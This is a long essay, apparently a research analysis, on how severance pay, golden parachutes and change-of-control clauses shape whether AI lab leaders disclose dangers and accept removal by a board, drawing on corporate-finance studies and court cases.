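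These results support the idea that S and W affect behaviour. They don't prove that paying a manager more would have changed any particular decision, because a bidder who plans to overhaul a company may both offer its managers less and give them honest reasons to object. A bigger problem in applying the results to safety is that a takeover bid usually raises the value of the managers' shares. *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2015) reports a median premium of 36% for US public companies acquired between 1990 and 2012. A lab leader removed over safety would get no premium and might see their shares fall.

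Jenter and Lewellen's main finding is better evidence that chief executives act on what they would lose, because it relies on age, which managers cannot choose. Many people plan to retire at about 65, so a chief executive close to that age has few years in the job to lose by selling the company. In data on US public companies from 1989 to 2007, the chance of a successful takeover was about 4.4% a year when the chief executive was just below retirement age, but 5.8% at ages 64 to 66. The rise was abrupt, so it is hard to explain by gradual changes in the companies or their leaders.

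Takeover premiums were about the same for older chief executives as for younger ones, so the younger ones were probably turning down sales that would have benefited shareholders. Jenter and Lewellen also checked whether older leaders were selling to cash in their own shares or to solve a succession problem, and found little sign of either.

Approaching retirement shrinks both W and B in the acceptance condition. The study cannot separate the two effects, so it does not show whether the younger chief executives were protecting their pay or their power. It also covers leaders who had only a few years left to lose, whereas Altman and Amodei are both in their early forties and could expect to run their labs for another two decades.

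The same study offers some support for lowering q. Jenter and Lewellen combined six measures of governance, including board independence and whether the chief executive also chaired the board. At companies that scored one standard deviation better, the effect of retirement age on takeovers fell from 2.4% to 0.7%, and companies with young chief executives were sold more often. Strong boards seem to have completed sales even when the chief executive had a lot to lose. But those boards had a buyer offering money and shareholders who wanted the deal, and a lab's board acting on a safety warning may have neither.

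Leaders may also demand higher pay in advance for the risk of being removed. Peters and Wagner (2014), in *The Executive Turnover Risk Premium*, used volatile industry conditions to identify chief executives who were more likely to be dismissed for reasons outside their control, and found that these executives earned more. A lab that adds a safety-removal clause to a contract should therefore expect the candidate to ask for higher pay. The extra pay gives the leader no reason to accept removal unless the contract lets the lab take it back after a fight, because otherwise the leader keeps it either way. The study did not measure how hard dismissed executives fought, and the dismissals in its data were not about safety.

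B is the hardest input to estimate. Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private Benefits of Control*, inferred it from 393 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries by comparing the price buyers paid per share with the market price shortly after the announcement. A buyer who pays more than the market price presumably expects benefits that ordinary shareholders don't get. On average, control was worth 14% of the value of a company's shares, with national averages ranging from −4% to 65%.

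Even 1% of a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $15 billion, five times the larger B in the worked example. That figure is not an estimate for Amodei, who has no controlling stake to sell. Buyers pay for control partly because it lets them steer the company's money towards themselves, a benefit other buyers would pay for too. But a lab leader who believes that a rival would handle the technology recklessly gets a benefit from control that has no market price and can't be measured from the sale of a controlling stake.

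## Severance pay

Under the acceptance condition, severance pays a leader to leave quietly. It can also affect what she tells the board before anyone has thought of removing her. A chief executive often learns before the directors do that a model has behaved dangerously in testing. If she would probably lose her job by telling them, and would leave with almost nothing, she has a good reason to keep it to herself.

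### Agreed in advance or negotiated at the door

A company can promise severance in the employment contract, years before any dispute, or it can offer money once it wants the executive gone. The second kind of payment is often called a golden handshake.

Companies tend to justify promising severance in advance as a way of keeping executives. The executive severance plan at Twilio, a communications software company, states that uncertainty about dismissal may cause the "departure or distraction of management personnel". Although this rationale does not concern candour, such a promise also affects how candid an executive is, because she knows what she will receive if she loses her job for reporting bad news.

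An offer made only when the directors move to remove her can't have that effect unless she expected it. But it lets the directors fit the payment to the dispute, and they can ask her in return to drop any lawsuit and stop recruiting colleagues. However, she can raise the price by making herself harder to remove. In the earlier worked example, each percentage point added to her chance of winning a fight raised the price by $7 million, so a leader who expects to negotiate eventually has a reason to start building support among investors and staff now.

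Andres Almazan and Javier Suarez modelled bargaining over a chief executive's removal in *Entrenchment and Severance Pay in Optimal Governance Structures* (2003). In their model, a strong board can replace the chief executive at any time by paying what the contract promises, while a weak board has to pay for the executive's consent. They found that combining a fairly weak board with generous severance can be good for shareholders, because an executive who feels secure will work on improvements that take years to produce results. For a lab worried about safety, that security is a drawback, since it comes partly from making dismissal expensive.

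Their model also assumes that the board and the chief executive know the same facts. Inderst and Müller (2009) point out in *CEO Replacement under Private Information* that the two sides therefore always agree to a replacement when it is worthwhile, and negotiate only over the price. A board that doesn't know its lab has built something dangerous won't start that negotiation.

### Paying for bad news

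In a 1997 paper on "early warning", Steven Levitt and Christopher Snyder modeled a worker who privately learns how a project is going and reports to a boss who can cancel it. If bad news leads to cancellation, the boss has to reward the worker for reporting it, even though the project has failed. In 2008, Andrea Eisfeldt and Adriano Rampini similarly found that managers who alone know how productive their assets are need a bonus to give up the unproductive ones. At a lab, the asset might be the computing power reserved for a training run that the lab's leader privately knows has gone wrong.

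Inderst and Müller applied this reasoning to the chief executive's own job. In their model, a board hires someone without knowing how well she will suit the company. She then privately learns roughly how much the company will earn if she stays. The board would like to replace her whenever the company would earn more under a successor, but she can keep her job by withholding the bad news.

A leader's pay for staying depends on results, so it is worth less to her when the news is bad. She leaves if severance is worth more than the pay she expects from staying. With no severance, practically nobody leaves, and each increase persuades a few more of the badly suited leaders to go.

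But severance also rewards coasting. A chief executive who does no work will get bad results, and she can then admit it and collect the payment. To make effort worthwhile, the company has to keep pay for staying well above severance:

average pay if she stays − severance ≥ cost of her effort ÷ probability that she stays

When severance rises, pay for staying has to rise too, which makes the leader keener to stay. A well-designed contract still produces more departures overall. Severance is expensive, though, because she could collect it without doing any work, so her expected pay rises by the full amount. A company that counts this cost will make fewer replacements than it would if it had all her information.

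### A danger that only the leader knows about

Suppose that if a chief executive supervises a new model carefully, it has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous, and only she learns which. Careful supervision costs her the equivalent of $24 million in effort and forgone opportunities. If she does not supervise it carefully, the model will be so flawed that it is certain to fail in public.

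The lab leader earns a bonus if the model runs for a year without a serious incident. A safe model has a 90% chance of this, and a dangerous one 30%. The numbers are invented, but the steps of the argument follow Inderst and Müller.

Without severance, a bonus of about $31 million is just enough to make the lab leader supervise carefully. If the model turns out to be dangerous, keeping quiet is worth 30% of that bonus to her, about $9 million, and speaking up is worth nothing, so she releases the model.

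Now the lab promises severance if she reports the danger and steps down. The severance has to be at least 30% of the bonus, or she will still prefer to gamble. The bonus also has to rise, because a leader who coasted could report the flaws and collect the severance. The smallest payments that solve both problems are a $50 million bonus and $15 million of severance. In millions of dollars, careful supervision then leaves her with

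0.8 × 0.9 × 50 + 0.2 × 15 − 24 = 15

which is exactly what she would get by coasting. She has no reason to raise a false alarm about a safe model, because staying with one is worth $45 million to her.

Her expected pay has gone up from $24 million to $39 million. The lab pays the extra $15 million to avoid a 14% chance of a serious incident. That price would be cheap if an incident cost the lab $1 billion.

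| Arrangement ($ million) | Bonus | Severance | Expected pay | Does she report the danger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No severance | 30.8 | 0 | 24 | No |
| Severance if she reports | 50 | 15 | 39 | Yes |
| The same, but the bonus requires five years without an incident | 42.9 | 4.3 | 28.3 | Yes |
| The same as the second row, but checks find half of hidden dangers and hiding one forfeits everything | 40 | 6 | 30 | Yes |
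| The same as the second row, but she also values keeping the job at 300 | 50 | 315 | 99 | Yes |

The third row assumes that a safe model has an 80% chance of five clean years and a dangerous one only 10%. Gambling on a dangerous model is then nearly worthless, so a small severance payment is worth more. *Incentives for CEOs to Exit* (Inderst and Mueller, 2005) made this point about share options, which pay nothing unless the company does well. *CEO Replacement Under Private Information* (Inderst and Mueller, 2010), the published version of their later model, concludes that making staying unattractive for bad chief executives may be better than simply rewarding them for quitting.

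In the fourth row, outside checks cut the necessary severance by more than half, but only because a leader who hides a danger loses the payment if the checks find it. Under an ordinary contract, a board that discovered the danger and dismissed her without cause would still owe her the severance. She would then need the full $15 million to speak up, even if the checks found half the dangers. A lab that wants its leader to speak up should therefore tie the severance to disclosure, or at least withhold it if she hides a danger.

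The last row is the most discouraging. If the leader values being in charge at $300 million, whatever happens to the model, her severance has to rise by the same amount. When a leader gets large private benefits from control, a lab could probably do more by improving its checks than by offering more severance.

A board may also be reluctant to dismiss a leader who has just told it the truth about a danger. If she could keep her job, the lab would only have to compensate her for the bonus she gave up by reporting it. Severance is needed when what she reported shows that she should not be in charge, for example because she had ordered staff to skip the tests.

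### Why topping up the payment can backfire

When a board replaces a chief executive, it is strongly tempted to pay her more than her contract promises, because her past effort no longer matters to it and a bigger payment makes her more likely to leave quietly. Inderst and Müller show that a company does better if it prevents its board in advance from adding to the agreed severance.

In the example, suppose she expects the board to raise her severance from $15 million to $25 million when it removes her. Careful supervision is now worth $17 million to her after the cost of her effort, but coasting is worth $25 million. The board meant the extra $10 million to keep her from fighting her removal, but expecting it leads her to neglect the model.

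Under a rule against top-ups, a payment fixed three years earlier might be far too small once a rival offers to hire the staff, as Microsoft did in 2023. A charter could allow a top-up only if an outside body agreed to it, which would at least stop the leader from counting on one.

How long severance protection lasts also matters. *Contract Length and Severance Pay* (Vladimirov) models a contract's length as the period during which dismissal triggers severance. Longer contracts are more expensive to end, but they discourage managers from concealing information or making results look better to avoid replacement. A lab leader whose severance expires in March has a reason to disclose bad news before then and to withhold anything she learns afterward, so safety severance should probably cover her whole tenure.

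### When a dangerous model is also a profitable one

Inderst and Müller assume that a better signal always makes high earnings more likely. This is reasonable when the signal is about whether a chief executive suits a company, but it may be false when the signal is about AI safety, because rushing a model can make it both dangerous and profitable.

Suppose the bonus depends on revenue, and a dangerous model has an 80% chance of reaching the target while a safe one, released later with more restrictions, has a 70% chance. Severance worth 80% of the bonus would persuade a leader with a dangerous model to report it. But a leader with a safe model expects only 70% of the bonus from staying, so she would claim that hers was dangerous too. No amount of severance would persuade only the leader with the dangerous model to report it, and steeper revenue bonuses make the problem worse. The five-year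 condition in the table works only because it pays for the absence of incidents, and it fails if the harm takes ten years to appear or kills so many people that the bonus no longer matters to anyone.

Hidden information can also lead boards to dismiss chief executives too often. *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes a model in which a chief executive may know that a project will be an easy success and hide this to earn more from it. Getting her to admit it can be so expensive that the board dismisses her more often than it should. Inderst and Müller also find too many dismissals when the board has the private information. A safety board with confidential evidence is in that position, so a lab should worry about wrongful removals as well as missed ones. Severance helps a little with both, since it makes a dismissal cost the company money.

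### Chief executives with AI advisers

A board can also learn bad news when the chief executive asks it for help. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) models what happens when she can ask an AI system instead. Directors in the model both advise and judge her, and asking them for help makes her look less able and raises the chance that they replace her. Shareholders encourage her to ask by choosing a board that will sometimes keep her even when a better candidate is available.

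In the model, a chief executive can solve on her own half of the problems she meets. An AI system that could solve 64% of the rest would leave 18% of all problems that neither can solve. She can consult it privately and almost for free, and the company can't stop her. She therefore goes to the board less often, and shareholders respond by choosing an even friendlier board. That board dismisses fewer chief executives and can pay them less because their jobs are safer.

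Giving the directors AI as well weakens this effect, but reverses it only if AI helps directors considerably more than it helps chief executives. At an AI lab, AI could easily help the leader more, since the leader may have had months of access to a model that the outside directors have barely used.

Ferreira and Li's model is about business deals that need a second opinion, and its chief executive isn't hiding a danger. But it gives a reason to doubt one informal safeguard, that a leader out of her depth will eventually have to tell somebody on the board. The shareholders in the model respond by choosing a friendlier board, which would be a bad remedy at an AI lab because such a board is less likely to remove anyone over safety. Paying for disclosure addresses the same problem without making the board more lenient.

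### What companies actually pay

Severance contracts for chief executives have become more common. *Managerial turnover and entrenchment* cites figures showing that 20% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had one in 1993 and more than 55% did in 2007. *Severance Agreements, Incentives, and the Cost of Debt* (Mansi, Nguyen and Wald, 2013) reports a rise from roughly 50% in 1990 to 82% in 2010 in a different dataset, which counts golden parachutes.

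Companies often make both kinds of promise. Mansi and colleagues read the filings of 50 randomly chosen companies that the dataset listed as having golden parachutes. Of these, 43 would also pay the chief executive if they dismissed her without a change of control. On average, the payment was about twice as large if control changed.

Departing executives often receive different amounts from what their contracts promise. David Yermack's *Golden Handshakes* (2006) examined 179 chief executives who left Fortune 500 companies. More than half got separation pay, the average package was worth $5.4 million, and boards awarded most of the money at their discretion. Shareholders reacted badly to news of these packages only when the chief executive had left voluntarily. That makes some sense, because a company gains very little by paying someone who was leaving anyway.

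In *Contractual Versus Actual Severance Pay Following CEO Turnover* (2015), Eitan Goldman and Peggy Huang compared the severance promised in chief executives' contracts with what S&P 500 companies actually paid. In about 40% of departures, the chief executive got more than the contract required, by an average of about $8 million. After voluntary departures, the extra pay was associated with weak governance. After forced departures, it seemed to help the company hand over smoothly to a successor.

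Raghavendra Rau and Jin Xu studied more than 3,600 severance agreements at 808 companies in 2013 and found that the contract terms largely determined what executives eventually got. Written agreements had become more common since the departures Yermack studied, which may partly explain why he found a looser match between promises and payments. Rau and Xu also found that companies were more likely to sign or revise these agreements when they faced a high risk of financial distress or takeover. Younger executives got better terms, which looks like insurance, since they have more future earnings to lose from a public failure.

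Goldman and Huang's result complicates the design of a removal package, because a lab leader who knows that boards often pay $8 million more than they owe has a reason to wait for a better offer. The top-up problem above depends on that expectation. But their evidence on forced departures suggests that extra payments at departure do secure some cooperation. None of these studies measured whether executives with better severance told their boards more, so the theory's central claim about disclosure has much less evidence than its claims about pay.

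### Severance at Anthropic

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed fourteen material contracts with its prospectus, covering severance among other subjects. Severance based on salary would be tiny compared with the value of Dario Amodei's stock. His salary was $654,167 in 2025 and is now $1.4 million. Three years of his current salary would be $4.2 million, about 2% of the value of the unvested stock he would lose by leaving and about 0.02% of the value of the shares he already owns. A sum like that could matter only to a hired executive with little stock.

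Anthropic pays for Dario Amodei's personal security, a benefit that he might lose if he left and that money alone would replace badly. Dina reports that the company spent $2,745,874 on it in 2025, more than four times his salary. It spent another $1,293,629 protecting Daniela Amodei. The board approved the spending because a security firm had found heightened risks linked to their jobs. A police report describes a threat from August 2026, when someone using Claude said that Amodei was "in his sights".

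A famous AI lab leader is still at risk after she leaves the job. A lab could promise to keep paying for her protection for, say, five years, which would cost about $14 million at the 2025 rate for Amodei's protection. Amodei could easily afford this himself, so the promise wouldn't persuade him to accept removal, but it would remove one practical reason for a less wealthy leader to hold on to the job.

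### Does a cushion make leaders reckless?

Severance pays a leader who is dismissed, so she loses less if a gamble fails. Suppose she can release a model carefully and earn $30 million for certain, or release it hastily for a 40% chance of $60 million and a 60% chance of dismissal. Without severance, the hasty release has an expected payoff of $24 million, so she releases the model carefully. If every dismissal brings $15 million in severance, the expected payoff of the hasty release rises to $33 million, and she takes the gamble.

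Mansi and colleagues provide the main evidence for this objection. Their initial data covered 3,379 non-financial US companies from 1990 to 2009. Idiosyncratic risk, the swings in a company's share price that the wider market doesn't explain, rose after a company adopted severance for its chief executive. There was some evidence that this risk fell when companies dropped severance. Companies with severance also had lower returns on their assets and lost their chief executives more often.

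Lenders seem to have noticed this, since among the 1,571 companies with suitable bonds, those with severance paid yield spreads about 10% higher. The yield spread is how much more interest a company pays than the US government, so a spread of 2 percentage points would rise to about 2.2. On $10 billion of debt, the extra 0.2 points would be $20 million a year, probably more than the severance itself would cost.

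Rau and Xu's results suggest that companies may offer severance because they expect trouble, which would produce the same pattern without any recklessness. Mansi and colleagues tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, a statistical method for isolating changes that the company's own prospects didn't cause. The increase in risk remained, both in that test and when they excluded companies that later faced takeover attempts. But their measure of severance is rather crude. It records whether a company had a golden parachute, and seven of the parachutes in their own sample of 50 companies paid nothing without a change of control.

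Mansi and colleagues attribute the higher turnover to greater risk and less effort. But Inderst and Müller predict that higher severance will come with more departures because leaders stop clinging to their jobs, which is what a lab would want. The lower returns fit Mansi and colleagues' explanation better, unless weaker companies were more likely to grant severance.

Share-price risk is also a poor measure of danger to the public. A drug company that bets on an unproven treatment becomes riskier for its shareholders without endangering anyone outside the company. A lab could release a dangerous model while its share price rises steadily. The objection applies to labs only if severance makes leaders careless about harm in general, which Mansi and colleagues didn't test.

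Paying severance only to leaders who disclose problems answers much of the objection. In the example of the hasty release, a leader who hid the problem and then lost her job would get nothing, so haste would again be worth $24 million to her and she would choose to be careful. She could still build something reckless, report it and collect the severance. The lab prevents this by keeping the reward for a safe model well above the severance, as in the earlier table, and by refusing to pay if she created the danger deliberately.

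The objection that severance could make a leader indifferent to failure hardly applies to a founder as rich as Amodei. A failure that cut Anthropic's share price by 5% would cost him about $1 billion, and no plausible severance would make him indifferent to that. The objection is more serious for a hired chief executive whose severance is a large part of her wealth, but she is also the kind of leader whom severance could persuade to leave.

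Removing severance pay while leaving the leader hard to dismiss would reduce one risk and increase another. Mansi and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers who were better protected from takeovers took fewer risks and preferred a "quiet life". Entrenchment may therefore make leaders more cautious on average, but it also leaves the board with no recourse if its own leader is not cautious.

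### When a charity pays

US tax law limits what a charity can give its leaders, which could matter at OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company. Section 4958 of the tax code applies when a public charity gives an insider something worth more than what the charity gets in return. The insider owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and another 200% if she doesn't pay the excess back in time. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 for each transaction.

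These rules favour severance agreed in advance. Fixed payments in a person's first contract with a charity are generally exempt from the test if she wasn't already an insider when she signed. An improvised payment to a sitting chief executive isn't exempt. The charity's directors can still gain a presumption that the payment is reasonable if people without a conflict of interest approve it, rely on data about comparable payments and record their reasons at the time. But comparable payments may be hard to find, because charities rarely pay $15 million to someone who admits that a product is dangerous.

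Section 4960 imposes a separate tax on the employer, equal to 21% of an employee's annual pay above $1 million. The tax also applies to payments for involuntary departure if they total at least three times the employee's average annual pay over the previous five years. The employer then owes 21% of everything above one year's average pay. If a nonprofit chief executive had averaged $1 million a year, severance of $15 million would cost the charity an extra $2.9 million, but the tax would not prohibit the payment.

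It is less clear how far either rule applies to OpenAI's commercial company. Under both, a charity generally controls a corporation when it owns more than half of the shares by vote or value. The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the company, but its sole power to appoint the directors suggests control. A lab with this structure should settle the question when it writes the contract, because directors who fear a personal tax bill will be slow to approve a payment during a crisis. Anthropic avoids the problem because it has no charitable parent.

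### Why bank regulators do the opposite

US banking law restricts payments to departing executives when a bank is in trouble, which is when such payments should be made according to the theory of disclosure. Since 1990, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, has had the power to prohibit or limit what it calls golden parachutes. In banking law, the term covers payments for leaving a troubled bank, whether or not the bank is being acquired.

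Under the FDIC's rules, a bank in troubled condition generally can't pay severance. The rules exempt ordinary pensions and modest severance plans that cover employees broadly. A troubled bank can also ask permission to promise severance to an outsider hired to rescue it. If it requests an exception for a departing executive, it has to address whether she committed fraud or was substantially responsible for the bank's troubles.

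The restriction protects the insurance fund and stops the people who ruined a bank from leaving with some of the remaining money. It also gives an executive a reason to hide losses, because she may lose her severance once the regulator learns how bad they are. Inderst and Müller predict that a binding cap on severance will leave chief executives more entrenched. In the example of the dangerous model, a cap of $5 million would make the leader stay silent again. The bonus would have to be at least $37 million to make careful supervision worthwhile, and gambling on a dangerous model would then be worth about $11 million to the leader, more than the capped severance.

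Banks can tolerate this because government examiners inspect their books and regulators can remove their executives, so the authorities depend less on a chief executive volunteering the truth. A lab could copy the bank rule with little loss if outsiders could find a concealed danger about as reliably as examiners find bad loans. Until then, the most useful part to borrow is the question about responsibility, which would let a lab pay severance to a leader who reported a danger and deny it to one who caused the danger and said nothing.

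## Payments triggered by a change of control

Since the early 1980s, many large US companies have promised their executives money if someone takes the company over. The official reason for these "golden parachutes" was that executives were blocking takeovers that would cost them their jobs (*Golden Parachutes and the Limits of Shareholder Voting*, Choi, Lund and Schonlau, 2019). Golden parachutes are the closest thing in ordinary business to paying a leader not to resist removal, and researchers have studied them for four decades.

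### What sets off the payment

According to Sepe and Whitehead's *Rethinking Chutes*, contracts typically define a change of control as someone acquiring at least 25% of the voting shares. Contracts often also include mergers, and some include the replacement of most directors by people the old board did not approve. That last event matters most for AI labs, because it can happen without anyone buying anything.

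Most parachutes have a double trigger, which means they pay out only if the company changes hands and the executive also loses her job. In 2014 Robert Marcus agreed to sell Time Warner Cable to Comcast less than two months after becoming its chief executive. He stood to receive nearly $80 million, but only if the sale went through and the company dismissed him without cause or he resigned for "good reason", which usually means a change such as a demotion or a pay cut. The deal collapsed, so it never triggered the payment.

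The cash part of a parachute is usually a multiple of the executive's salary and bonus. In *On the Importance of Golden Parachutes* (Fich, Tran and Walkling, 2013), at least three-quarters of the companies used a multiple of three or less, and the highest was 5.25. The average payment to a chief executive was $4.9 million.

Companies often limit change-of-control payments to three times an executive's pay because of a tax rule that Congress passed in 1984. If payments connected with a change of control reach three times the executive's average taxable pay over the previous five years, she owes an extra 20% tax on everything above one year's average, and the company loses its tax deduction for that amount.

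Suppose an executive's pay has averaged $1 million. A parachute of $2,999,999 triggers no penalty. If it is one dollar larger, she owes $400,000 in extra tax and the company loses a deduction worth $420,000. Some companies promise to cover the executive's extra tax with a payment called a gross-up. If her income tax rate is 40%, the company must pay her another $1 million to cover the $400,000, because she owes both income tax and the extra tax on the gross-up.

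Since 2011, companies that ask shareholders to approve a merger have also had to let them vote on executives' golden parachutes. The vote is advisory and seems to have done little to limit them. Choi and colleagues studied its first six years and found that parachutes grew faster in dollar terms than before, though not relative to annual pay. Companies that changed a parachute shortly before the vote tended to make it larger. Directors have little reason to care about the result, because they usually leave after the sale and never face those shareholders again. If a trust replaced a lab's directors, there would be no merger to approve, so the law would not require even this vote.

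### Easier takeovers, lower returns

Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2014), in *Golden Parachutes and the Wealth of Shareholders*, tested whether golden parachutes make takeovers easier and whether shareholders end up better off. They used eight surveys of US companies' governance rules, published between 1990 and 2006. Each survey covered 1,400 to 2,000 companies, which together made up more than 90% of the value of the main US stock exchanges. The proportion of companies with parachutes rose from 50% to 78% over the period. The study excluded companies with more than one class of voting shares, so a company like SpaceX would not have been in the sample.

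In an average year, 6.7% of the companies with parachutes received a takeover bid, compared with 4.7% of those without. Companies with parachutes also tended to be smaller, more indebted and less highly valued. After adjusting for such differences, Bebchuk and colleagues still found that companies with parachutes were roughly 30% more likely to receive a bid and about a third more likely to be acquired.

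In completed deals, shareholders received a premium about 4 percentage points lower if the chief executive had a golden parachute. These chief executives may have bargained less hard, or accepted low bids that they would otherwise have fought.

These two effects change shareholders' expected gain in opposite directions. Suppose a company without a parachute has a 4% chance of a takeover next year, at a premium of 36%. Its shareholders' expected gain is 1.44% of the company's value. If a parachute raises the chance to 5.3% and lowers the premium to 32%, the expected gain is 1.7%. In the real data, the increase in expected gain was about a third of a percentage point a year, so the higher chance of a deal outweighed the lower premium.

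An executive might ask for a parachute because she privately expects a bid, in which case the parachute would predict the takeover without causing it. If that were the whole explanation, parachutes adopted in the last two or three years should predict takeovers much better than older ones. Bebchuk and colleagues found that a new parachute was associated with a 4 percentage point higher chance of acquisition before the next survey and an older one with a 3 point higher chance, a difference that could be due to chance. This is fairly good evidence that parachutes change how executives behave.

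The results for share returns were much worse. The researchers compared companies that adopted parachutes with companies without them, adjusting for four common influences on returns.

| Period | Yearly return relative to companies without parachutes |
| --- | --- |
| Before adoption | −6.9% |
| Around adoption | −4.4% |
| After adoption | −4.4% |
| After adoption, including companies that buyers acquired | −3.8% |

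These figures give larger companies more weight. When every company counted equally, the gap was 2.4% around adoption and 3.3% afterwards. The last row of the table includes shareholders' takeover premiums, so easier takeovers did not make up for the poor returns.

It is much less clear that the parachutes caused those returns. The gap was largest before companies adopted parachutes, when parachutes could not have caused it. Companies in decline may be more likely to adopt parachutes and then keep declining. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that this explains part of the pattern, and claim only that their results are consistent with parachutes also doing harm. The evidence that parachutes make takeovers easier is stronger than the evidence that they make companies worse.

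### How the same payment can weaken discipline

Parachutes could still plausibly do harm by weakening a chief executive's incentive to work hard. Suppose a takeover would cost her $20 million in lost pay and status, and running the company lazily raises the yearly chance of a takeover from 4% to 10%. Without a parachute, running it lazily would cost her an extra $1.2 million a year on average.

With a $15 million parachute, she would lose only $5 million in a takeover, so she would have much less reason to fight one. But laziness would now cost her only $300,000 a year. The parachute cuts both her incentive to resist a bid and her incentive to avoid provoking one by three-quarters. For this reason, Bebchuk calls parachutes a "highly imperfect" remedy in *For Whom Golden Parachutes Shine*.

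If the parachute were $25 million, she would gain $5 million from any takeover, including one at a price she privately knew was too low. At an AI lab, a sale might also harm people other than the shareholders, because it could end the power of a trust or nonprofit to choose the directors. An ordinary parachute could therefore reward a leader for selling the lab to a less careful owner.

Sepe and Whitehead are more favourable to parachutes. They argue that parachutes matter most long before any bid, because they protect executives who invest in work that takes years to pay off. Without that protection, an executive might avoid a long research project, since a temporary fall in profits could bring a takeover before the project succeeded. They find that parachutes tend to raise the value of innovative companies, which can be true even if the average effect across all companies is negative. AI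 labs are innovative, and a chief executive worried about a takeover might cut a long programme of safety research.

### Why other studies reached different answers

The earliest of the main studies, Lambert and Larcker's *Golden parachutes, executive decision-making, and shareholder wealth* (1985), found that share prices rose when companies adopted parachutes. But parachutes were new then, and investors may have taken their adoption as a sign that a bid was coming. A price rise over a few days is also weak evidence of how executives will behave over the next five years. The longer comparison by Bebchuk and colleagues can detect changes in executives' behaviour, but its results also reflect any other problems at the company.

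Hartzell, Ofek and Yermack (2002), in *What's In It For Me?*, studied the payments that chief executives obtained while negotiating the sale of their companies, using 311 acquisitions from 1995 to 1997. In 12% of cases, the board increased the chief executive's golden parachute at the last minute, by an average of about $3.3 million. In 27%, the chief executive got a special bonus, which averaged $4.4 million. Those who became officers of the buying company received about $4.7 million less in these extra payments, so they seem to have accepted less money in return for a job.

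Shareholders tended to receive lower premiums when the chief executive got special treatment, such as extra cash or a job with the buyer. This evidence is rather weak, because none of the seven kinds of special treatment had a statistically significant effect alone and their combined effect was only marginally significant. The pattern was clearer among chief executives who owned less stock and so lost less from a low price. *Do Target CEOs Sell Out Their Shareholders to Keep Their Job*, a later study of the same conflict of interest, found no sign of lower premiums when the buyer kept the chief executive on.

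An executive who negotiates a payment during a sale may have to offer the buyer something in return, such as a lower price for the company. She doesn't need to concede anything if she already has a parachute from years earlier. This is another reason for a lab to fix its removal payments in advance.

Fich and colleagues measured how much parachutes mattered to chief executives by dividing each parachute by the pay the executive would lose if the takeover went through. Across 851 takeover offers from 1999 to 2007, the average parachute was $4.9 million, about an eighth of the average loss of about $40 million.

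When parachutes covered more of the loss, deals were more likely to succeed. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between companies, raised the completion rate by 6.9 percentage points and lowered the premium by 2.6 points. For shareholders the two effects cancelled out almost exactly:

- At the average, an 87.8% chance of a 35.9% premium is worth 31.5%.
- With the larger parachute, a 94.7% chance of a 33.3% premium is also worth 31.5%.

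These calculations cover only companies that have received an offer. When Fich and colleagues included companies that received none, they also found that parachutes went with higher expected premiums. The takeover findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. A parachute makes a company more likely to receive a bid and the bid more likely to succeed, but shareholders get somewhat less from each bid. The main dispute is over how parachutes affect a company when there is no bid.

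### When replacing the board makes debt repayable

A parachute for one executive rarely costs enough to stop a takeover. Sepe and Whitehead cite an average cost for parachutes of 0.31% of the company's market value. Change-of-control clauses in loans can cost far more. Some, called proxy puts, let lenders demand repayment if most of the directors change, which can make shareholders afraid to replace a bad board.

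The Delaware Court of Chancery examined a repayment term triggered by a change in board control in *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Amylin Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (Lamb, 2009). Amylin, a drug company, had borrowed $575 million by selling notes. The holders could demand repayment if "continuing directors" no longer made up a majority of the board. A continuing director was anyone who was on the board when Amylin issued the notes, or whose election or nomination the continuing directors later approved.

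Amylin also had a bank loan with a stricter clause. A director who first joined the board through a contested election could not count as a continuing director, even if the existing directors approved that person.

In 2009, two investors each nominated five candidates for Amylin's 12 board seats. If six or more had won, Amylin might have had to repay $915 million immediately, and it had only $817 million in cash and short-term investments. Amylin's notes were trading far below face value, so the holders would have wanted full repayment.

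Vice Chancellor Stephen Lamb ruled that Amylin's board could approve the rival candidates for the purposes of the notes while campaigning against them, if it acted in good faith and respected its duties to the company. The bank lenders agreed to waive their stricter clause for a fee. Shareholders then elected two of the rival candidates, and the chairman and the lead director lost their seats, according to Goodwin Procter's *San Antonio Decision Instructive for Boards on Impinging Shareholder Franchise* (2009).

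Amylin's directors had not known about the clause in the notes. The underwriters' lawyers had included it in their first draft, and nobody changed it. A committee of directors asked the company's lawyers whether the notes contained anything unusual, and the lawyers said no. The court did not find that the directors had breached their duty of care, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision (Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher, 2009, *Prediction Protection*). The pension fund that sued later asked for $5.6 million in legal fees for disabling the two clauses (Noble, *San Antonio Fire & Police Pension Fund v. Bradbury*).

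The same court went further in *Kallick v. SandRidge Energy, Inc* (Strine, 2013). SandRidge, an oil and gas company, sold shares to the public at $26 in 2007, and by 2013 they were worth less than $6. A hedge fund with 7% of the shares asked other shareholders to replace all the directors. The directors warned that replacing the board would let lenders demand repayment of $4.3 billion. That was more than SandRidge's market value and six times its cash, according to BLB&G's *SandRidge Energy, Inc*, an account by lawyers for the shareholder who sued.

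SandRidge's directors could have removed the threat by approving the hedge fund's candidates, but they avoided deciding. Chancellor Leo Strine barred them from campaigning against the hedge fund until they approved its candidates. He held that directors could refuse approval only if the newcomers posed a serious risk to the company, for example because they were dishonest or had specific plans that would endanger its ability to repay creditors. Directors could not refuse just because they believed they would run the company better themselves.

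A clause like this can influence a vote even if nobody would ever use it. SandRidge's clause was probably less dangerous than its directors first claimed. The debt was trading above the price at which lenders could demand repayment, so most of them would have lost money by demanding it. The directors admitted this the day after the court scheduled a hearing.

### Would the rulings protect a safety board?

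These rulings would help a lab's trust or nonprofit less than they helped the shareholders of Amylin and SandRidge, particularly because of Strine's exception for plans that endanger repayment. A trust might elect new directors to get the lab to withdraw a dangerous model. If that model brings in most of the revenue, the old directors could honestly argue that the plan endangers repayment.

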